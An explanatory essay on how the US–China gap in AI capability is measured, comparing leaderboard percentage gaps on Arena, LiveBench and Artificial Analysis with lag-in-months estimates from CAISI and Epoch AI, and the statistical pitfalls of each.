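# Measuring the US–China gap in AI capability

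## What the gap is, and which gap matters

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and governments, companies and researchers regularly estimate the gap between them, with very different results. In spring 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent. On 1 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests American and Chinese models, put it at about eight months. The first figure is the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model on a public leaderboard. The second is how much earlier American models had reached the level of the best Chinese model that spring.

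People still cite both kinds of figure. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models trailed by up to nine months. Both can be true, since gaining a few points of score may take many months of work.

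### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Its developer trains it by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's parameters, of which there may be trillions, to improve the outputs. Training the model and then running it to answer questions or carry out work both use AI compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Each additional copy in use needs chips to run on.

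Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving olympiad problems or repairing real software. In a held-out benchmark, the tester keeps the tasks private so that no model can have trained on them.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers pay to send it requests. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are closed. The Chinese developers that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba (maker of Qwen) and ByteDance, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. China also has a wider field of developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of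 Chinese ones.

### From chips to power

A model is one link in the chain that *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes. Data centres use chips, electricity and water to supply compute. Compute, data and skilled workers together produce frontier models. A country that has both the models and the compute to run them can put AI to work. The economic and military effects that make governments care about AI follow only after that.

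A country can lead at one link in the chain and trail at the next. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, yet China generated more than twice as much electricity in 2025. Further down the chain, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that American models keep a clear lead in overall performance, while Chinese models have overtaken them in downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Even within robotics, American firms have some of the best models for controlling robots, while Chinese firms have the supply chain to build robots in quantity.

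The size of a lead also doesn't carry over from one link to the next. According to IFP, America's tenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of only about eight months in models. People who describe America as "ten times" or "eight months" ahead may therefore be looking at the same facts.

### Two ways to count a lag

Even at a single link, "months behind" can mean two things. Suppose one test score captured everything a model can do, and the best models of two imaginary countries scored as follows.

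| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 100 | 90 |
| July 2025 | 110 | 100 |
| January 2026 | 130 | 110 |

In January 2026 the follower scores 110. The leader reached 110 in July 2025, so the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now, is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present 130. The follower has been gaining 20 points a year, and at that pace it arrives in January 2027, which makes twelve months. (Its score is also about 15 percent lower, for those who prefer percentages.)

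The leader's jump from 110 to 130 did not change the backward-looking lag, which is still six months, as it was in July 2025. It did double the forward-looking lag, to twelve months, but that figure is a forecast that depends on the follower's pace. The lag would grow to twenty-four months if a chip shortage halved that pace, and shrink to six if the follower learned to copy the leader and doubled it.

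The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a scale that combines many benchmarks, American models had reached Kimi K3's level about five months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April, scored well above Kimi K3. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release and nearly eight months after Kimi K3's. scaling01 notes that people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the first, backward-looking lag.

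### Why the best model might decide

Which of these gaps should worry or reassure people depends on what they think AI is for. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) divides the competition into four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and a country's political stability through the economic transition. It ranks capability first, on the grounds that better models also drive adoption and distribution.

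Cyber operations are the clearest case. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. With access to it, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure. The argument is sound up to a point. A flaw is most useful to an attacker before the defender knows about it, so being the only one with such a model for a few months is a large advantage, but it shrinks considerably once defenders have patched.

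A larger claim, made by Anthropic, is that an advantage in compute compounds into a durable lead. More compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models then take over more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of this loop (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

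A short lead might then become decisive, because the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Researchers often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. If that length doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's models handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software work at about four months, so a lag of eight months means a factor of four. (With the seven months that IFP uses, the factor is 2.2.) If automated research cut the doubling time to one month while the follower stayed eight months behind, the factor would be 256.

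That result depends on two conditions. First, progress must really accelerate. The evidence for this was split in August. IFP reported that Anthropic's own tests showed a new, steeper trend, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup. Second, the follower must be unable to take what the leader has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early advantages don't last. In 2024 the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Yet no durable gap in capability appeared, because algorithms became more efficient and knowledge spread.

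This is a fair reading of the record up to 2025, but people did most of the research in those years, so the record cannot settle what happens when models do. Theft is a more serious problem for the view that a short lead could be decisive, because a rival that stole the parameters of an automated researcher would also gain the ability to automate its own AI research. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

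### Why numbers and use might decide

A country's AI capability depends on how many copies of a model it can run, as well as on how good the model is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in compute, about nine to one, matters more than the American lead of a few months in research. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in firms, laboratories and the armed forces.

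Parrack treats nine as something of a minimum. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each spends 0.5 units on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deploying AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of seventeen to one. The advantage is smaller in research because experiments cannot all run at the same time. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might work only 1.9 times as fast.

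The ratio of workers assumes that running a copy takes the same compute on both sides, which may not be true. Chan points out that Chinese developers, short of chips, have put great effort into models that activate only part of their parameters for each piece of text, and into compressing models to run on less hardware. But American developers pursue efficiency too, and only an enormous difference in efficiency would cancel a nine-to-one ratio.

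For military use, Clancy and Naugle propose measuring both the quality and the quantity of a country's AI. They compare AI to combat aircraft: a small fleet of fifth-generation jets would fare well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, but a country also needs enough aircraft and the ability to build its own. Their measure of national power in AI therefore includes the total compute available to run AI and three counts of frontier models, covering the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. Their model is qualitative, and they give no estimates for either country.

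It is disputed whether a lead of a few months would matter on a battlefield. Anthropic expects a new capability in targeting or in coordinating drone swarms to be deployed within weeks, and notes that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models for such work. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei, finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard's argument is the stronger one so far, because the purchases show that the Chinese military finds the models useful but not how much worse off it would be with last year's.

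The most developed case against watching the frontier comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies how Britain rose in the first industrial revolution, how the United States and Germany overtook it in the second, and how Japan challenged the United States in the third, the information revolution. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that came out ahead were those that spread general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Such diffusion needs a broad base of people with ordinary competence in the technology, so schools and training institutions matter more than a few excellent laboratories.

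China's government promotes the use of AI in everything from factories to hospitals. Even so, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding finds the United States better placed to spread AI because more of its training institutions meet a baseline of quality, and advises Washington to concentrate on "running fast" rather than on restricting China's access to technology.

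Ding and Anthropic disagree mainly about timescale. In an interview with the *South China Morning Post* (2026), Ding described a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades. An eight-month lead matters little over that period. But if AI takes over its own development within a few years, diffusion may not follow the past pattern, and none of Ding's three revolutions involved a technology that did its own research. Anthropic accepts some of Ding's argument, conceding that China could overcome its deficit in capability by putting slightly weaker models to use faster and more widely.

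Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that a country could dominate AI without owning the strongest model, and that Beijing is therefore promoting systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains how these exports could give China influence. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before China opened the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members from the Global South. Beijing's bid to write the rules for AI would gain little support if China had no good models to offer.

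For this purpose, a model has to be good enough and cheap enough, but it doesn't have to be the best. The influence is limited, though, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, so it earns its developer little money and Beijing cannot shut it off. Chinese agencies have also reportedly discussed restricting foreign downloads.

### The lead as time

Finally, some people value a lead for what its holder could do with the time. IFP wants to extend the American lead so that the United States can manage the risks of automated AI research and bargain with China from a position of strength. In August it expected a model with Mythos Preview's abilities to be in wide use among Chinese organisations by the end of 2026, which left about four months to repair vulnerable software.

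That is a forward-looking lag, and the estimate amounts to adding the usual eight months to Mythos Preview's April release. The defenders would have had until March based on scaling01's trend line. The backward-looking lag helps people prepare for a rival's arrival only to the extent that it predicts the forward-looking lag.

Amodei would use the time to work on alignment, which means making models reliably do what their developers intend. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without giving up the American lead. Parrack also thinks the US could slow down and keep its lead, because it would still have more compute.

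Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the American lead is far too short to make the risks very small, which would take many years of slowdown. IFP believes that better policy might, at best, extend the lead to over two years. By Lifland's estimate, even that would be too short, and the United States would probably need China to agree to slow down as well.

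## Leaderboard scores and percentage gaps

Most of the percentages people quote for the American lead come from public rankings of models. The three most important rankings use quite different evidence.

Arena is a website where a visitor types in any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. By April 2026 Arena had collected over 3.5 million votes, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Arena uses the votes to calculate an Elo rating for every model. The difference between two models' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

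The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of benchmarks and publishes a weighted average of the results, the Intelligence Index. The current version has nine tests, and office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. The tests are mostly in English.

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built LiveBench to limit contamination, which happens when test questions are in a model's training data, so the model can repeat answers it has already seen. They regularly add questions drawn from recent sources. A program checks each response against a known correct answer, so LiveBench needs neither voters nor an AI judge.

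### Arena and the 2.7 percent

The figure of 2.7 percent comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In March the top American model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

On an Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a vote with probability

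P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a 39-point gap, this gives 0.556. Leaving ties aside, voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time and the Chinese model's about 44 percent.

The 2.7 percent figure has no meaning because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The percentage gap would then fall to 1.6 percent, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4 percent.

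Elo percentages also sound small even when one model is clearly better. In May 2023 GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which Stanford HAI gives as 15.2 percent. A model with that lead wins 73 percent of votes. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap between the two countries had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but the older figures are differences in benchmark scores and cannot be compared with an Elo percentage.

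In Arena's ratings for 16 to 22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488. The difference was again 39 points, so the odds have barely moved, but the same calculation now gives a gap of 2.6 percent because both ratings had risen. The limited number of votes leaves the difference uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the American model's share of votes is between 54 and 57 percent.

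A 56 percent win rate can hide a large difference in ability, because many requests are easy. Suppose four out of five requests are easy enough that both models answer equally well and voters split evenly. On the remaining hard requests, the stronger model wins 80 percent of votes. Overall, it wins 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent of votes.

There are signs that this is happening. Arena's voters could not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6, which still had 1,503 points in November, from Claude Fable 5.2, the newer Anthropic model that leads the Artificial Analysis index, which had the same score. Arena separately ranks agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, by net improvement instead of Elo. In that ranking, Fable 5.2 scored 27.4 percent and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, scored 7.3 percent.

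Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer or has neater headings, so Arena offers ratings statistically corrected for length and formatting. Stanford HAI used the corrected ratings, but a pleasant tone can still raise a model's rating.

Developers can also adapt to the site. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers gain an advantage if they can privately test several variants of a model on Arena. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each rated with a typical random error of 5 points, and publishes only the best result, it gains about 8 points on average. That is noticeable beside a gap of 39 points, though American and Chinese developers can both do it.

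### LiveBench and the 3 percent

The gap of around 3 percent that China Daily reported in October came from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. According to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, Bloomberg's analyst Robert Lea compared the LiveBench scores of Anthropic's best model (83.4) and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (81.1), which was released in September.

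LiveBench has a real zero, the score of a model that gets everything wrong, so a percentage gap between two scores is meaningful. DeepSeek's model earned about 3 percent fewer points than Anthropic's. But it also lost 14 percent more points (18.9 out of 100, compared with 16.6), a difference that someone who has to find and fix a model's mistakes would notice.

The percentage gap in scores also shrinks as scores approach 100, even when the ratio between the two models' errors stays the same. If the follower always makes 14 percent more errors than the leader, it scores 43 when the leader scores 50, a gap of 14 percent. When the leader scores 83.4, the gap is under 3 percent.

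The trend in the gap has attracted more attention than any single figure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026 and about 9 percent in May. It then fell to 6 percent in June, as reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and to 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release. Chinese models improved over those months, and V4.1 Flash reached sixth place on LiveBench. But readers can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the fall came from China catching up and how much from both countries nearing the top of the scale.

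Refreshing the questions also makes the trend harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores are comparable within a release. Scores from January and October may be based on different sets of tasks.

### Artificial Analysis: from 3 points to 18

Three weeks after Lea judged DeepSeek's model comparable to the leading American systems, an updated version scored 32 on a new edition of the Intelligence Index, while the top model scored 58.

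The index has given very different gaps during 2026, partly because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 4.1 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| Early autumn | 4.3 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 9 |
| 26 October | 4.3 | 58 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 |
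| 27 October | 5 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 12 |
| 8 December | 5 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (MiniMax-M4) | 18 |

In April the gap had been 6 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the July scores just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The newsletter The Code carried the first results for version 4.3 of the test, in which Kimi K3's score fell from 57 to 44. The American leaders' scores fell too, because Artificial Analysis had made the test harder.

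The clearest case of a new leaderboard version changing the gap came in October. On the 26th, a South Korean newspaper reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in Artificial Analysis's evaluation, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026). The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which the gap was 12 points.

New American models then widened the gap. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. The best Chinese score rose by only one point, to 47, with MiniMax-M4, which MiniMax released on 3 December. In total, the gap grew by 15 points between 26 October and 8 December. Nine of those points came from changing the tests and six from new models.

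In the December standings, reported by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), every Chinese model has dropped out of the top ten. Ranks exaggerate such changes. Three American companies fill all ten places because each enters several models, and the tenth-place model scores only four points above MiniMax-M4. Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted, because other developers released better models.

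It is also unwise to turn the 18 points into a percentage. Part of the office-work score is an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by counting 500 as zero and 2,500 as full marks. A different zero would change the percentage, as it does on Arena. American AI models also judge some of the answers in that test. Artificial Analysis draws the judges from three developers to limit favouritism, but none of the three is Chinese.

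### Leaked and worn-out tests

In version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the share that rests on private questions or answers from 45 to 60 percent and added more long, complicated tasks. 虎嗅网's article argues that the change exposed Chinese models that had, in effect, been trained to pass exams, though the new version may be different without being fairer.

That is not the whole explanation, because the gap would then be widest on the private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader by 27 percentage points on CritPt, the private physics test, but by more on two tests that are not private: 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks.

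Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work that was already in the old index. This fits the suspicion that Moonshot tuned its model to familiar tests, but the model could just as easily be good at command-line work. The harder, less familiar tasks probably explain more of the widening of the gap than secrecy does.

American developers face the same suspicion. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards and of possibly training on benchmark data. Meta disputed this.

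Even a fairly run test becomes saturated once all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, and it then no longer separates them. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for this reason.

The physics test CritPt shows how much easy questions can narrow a gap. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of its 70 questions because it removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45 percent. If both models can solve all 30 removed questions, they would score 84 and 69 percent on the full test, and the gap would be 15 percentage points instead of 27.

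Faulty questions have a similar effect. Stanford HAI reports a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, from 2 percent of one mathematics test to 42 percent of another. If a wrong answer key made 5 of LiveBench's 100 points impossible to earn, the American leader would have lost 11.6 points through its own errors and DeepSeek's model 13.9. DeepSeek's model would then be making 20 percent more errors than the American leader instead of 14 percent more.

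### Choosing which tests to report

Developers choose which of their own test results to publish when they release a model. Moonshot published results from 35 tests for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Moonshot chose 12 tests of agents, 12 of vision, 8 of coding and 3 of reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 found no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or how efficiently the model reasons, and no serious mathematics apart from a few questions within broader tests. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model then seven months old.

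The win over GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore fragile. If Moonshot had added four tests in areas where Kimi K3 is weaker, and the model had lost all four, it would have won 19 of 39, which is less than half. The 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are much harder to attribute to the choice of tests. Moonshot would have had to leave out at least 25 defeats for the full results to be a tie.

Independent testers confirmed some of Moonshot's claims. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in Arena's blind votes preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios warned that the model had been available for only hours. By late November, Kimi K3 was 22nd in that ranking, 165 points behind the American model Fable 5.2, so voters would have chosen Fable 5.2's work over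 Kimi K3's about 72 percent of the time.

### How hard the models may try

A modern model's score also depends on how long it works on each question before answering. Artificial Analysis lets every reasoning model produce as much text as its developer allows, and most of the headline scores come from the highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98. This 23-point difference is larger than the gap between the best American and Chinese models in December.

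Testing at full effort makes sense for measuring the most a country's models can do. It is less suitable for estimating how much work a country can get done with a limited number of chips, which depends heavily on how much compute each answer takes.

Until recently, adjusting for cost tended to help Chinese models. In July, Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04), but Artificial Analysis (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at only $0.04. By December, adjusting for cost hurt some of the best Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

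虎嗅网's article concludes that China's price advantage has almost gone. That is too sweeping, since DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from V4.1 Flash, while Anthropic charges $40 for the same amount from Fable 5.2. Prices are also an imperfect guide to the computing power a model needs, because some developers have higher profit margins than others and some may sell at a loss.

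### What the rankings are good for

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limits, but maintains that no other measure is a more useful summary for comparing language models. Even scaling01, who objects that the company picks the weights by hand and ignores how difficult each test is, finds that the rankings match users' experience well. scaling01 suggests reading the index as a measure of "everyday usefulness" rather than general intelligence. Epoch AI likewise considers LiveBench useful for tracking how practical models are.

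Arena is perhaps the best of the three measures of everyday use. Visitors submit their own requests, so developers cannot obtain the questions in advance, and the same visitors judge the answers.

The small gap on Arena is evidence that, for ordinary requests, people like the best Chinese model's answers almost as much as the best American model's. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities and can be better at tasks in Chinese, but are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. The Intelligence Index would miss any advantage in Chinese because it is mostly in English.

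A company choosing an office assistant may need to know little more than that American and Chinese models are nearly equal in everyday use. This near parity also supports those who, like Ding, care most about how widely a country can spread AI through its economy. But it is poor evidence about cyberattacks or automated research, where success may depend on the hardest tasks. The American lead on those tasks was wide in late 2026.

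## Lag in months: how test results become a time gap

To calculate a lag in months, researchers combine each model's test results into one ability score, then measure how many months earlier the leading country first had a model with the follower's score. Moving the zero of the scale doesn't change the order of the models or their release dates, so a lag avoids the problem that makes Elo percentages meaningless. But it depends on which tests go into the score and how researchers match scores to dates.

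### From test results to one score

CAISI uses the simplest version of item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model's chance of succeeding at a task is the logistic function of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model three units above it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

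Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer estimates them from the test results. It starts with guesses, calculates each model's chance of success on each task, and adjusts the guesses until the actual results are as probable as possible. Models don't all have to take the same tasks, because the estimates account for each task's difficulty.

Task difficulty cancels out when comparing two models. Among the tasks that only one of them solves, a model whose ability is higher by *g* is the solver e^*g* times as often as the other. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead makes this ratio ten, as in Elo ratings.

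Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, also puts many benchmarks on one scale. It works with each benchmark's overall score and, as scaling01 explains, gives the benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and *s* is the slope. If *D* is 150 and *C* is 155, the model should score 62 percent with a slope of 0.1 and 88 percent with a slope of 0.4. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better, so it has more influence on their estimated capability. CAISI's version gives every task the same slope, which is simpler but ignores differences in how well tasks separate models.

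The ECI scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### From a score to a date

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. No record-setting American model had exactly that score, but GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 on 5 March.

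The simplest solution is to use the nearest model. Kimi K3's lag is 5.3 months counted from the American model that scored just below it and 4.4 months from the one just above. Interpolation assumes that the American frontier rose evenly between those two releases. It would then have passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3 on about 18 February, which gives a lag of 4.9 months.

Researchers can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines in time. scaling01 prefers this method because a single lucky or unlucky release affects it less, and estimated a gap of 6.1 months using a preliminary, lower score for Kimi K3. However, trend lines are slow to show real changes in the rate of progress, including any Chinese acceleration that began with Kimi K3.

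The uncertainty in the score affects the lag more than the choice between these methods does. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Interpolation gives a lag of 7.3 months at the bottom of that range and 3.8 months at the top, even if the American scores are exactly right.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI tested both on nine benchmarks in five domains, with these results in percent:

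| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 90 |
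| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 79 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 96 |

The fit gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800, each ± 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance, and if V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61 percent chance.

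No row of the table seems to show a fourteenfold advantage. Even on the cyber test, the odds of success differ by a factor of only five. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If V4 Pro has a 99 percent chance of solving each task in one third of a test, 50 percent in another third and 1 percent in the rest, it scores 50 percent overall. A model with 14 times the odds on every task scores only 69 percent, because it can barely improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

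To convert the 460 points into a lag in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model with about the same ability as V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. The trend lines for the two countries were also roughly eight months apart.

The American frontier therefore rose about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score changes the lag by about two weeks. The choice of tests changes it far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released only about two months earlier.

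In mathematics, V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5, but all three tests are school-level competitions that leading models have almost mastered. GPT-5.5's total lead amounts to fewer than three of their 143 problems. V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests, so the lag would be under three months if judged by these tests alone.

V4 Pro did much worse on the two held-out benchmarks. It scored 44 percent against 78 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and 46 percent against 79 on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, which a few outside parties may have seen. The contrast is sharpest in software, where V4 Pro trailed by 7 percentage points on the public test and by 34 on the private one.

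OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern as DeepSeek's model, scoring 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one. The pattern is therefore not enough to show that DeepSeek trained its model for the public test. PortBench may simply be harder, so that weaker models from any country do worse on it.

### Objections to CAISI's method

Some developers dismissed the evaluation as a "hit piece". According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), they argued that held-out tests such as PortBench are biased against open-weight models, whose developers cannot prepare for them. CAISI answered that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results.

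The objection as stated is weak, since a private test is meant to stop every developer from preparing. A stronger version is that American companies could in principle have seen the tasks, because CAISI reached their models through online services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. Committing in advance also doesn't prevent a tester from choosing benchmarks on which Chinese models were already known to do badly.

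The weights are open to question too. CAISI gives each domain a fifth of the weight and divides it equally among the benchmarks in that domain. The cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 therefore count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth, so half of the weight falls on the three tests, out of nine, where V4 Pro was furthest behind. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably choose different weights and get a shorter lag.

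CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it ran the model properly.

The best evidence for CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government and uses its own selection of benchmarks and a different formula. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150. By interpolation, that is a lag of about nine months.

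However, one developer's lag is not necessarily the country's. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and Epoch AI scores that model higher, at 151.0. K2.6's lag was about six months. The two models' error bars overlap, so it is uncertain which was better.

### GLM-5.2 and cyber ability

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. When Z.ai released the model on 16 June, it was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it less than two and a half months behind. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6.

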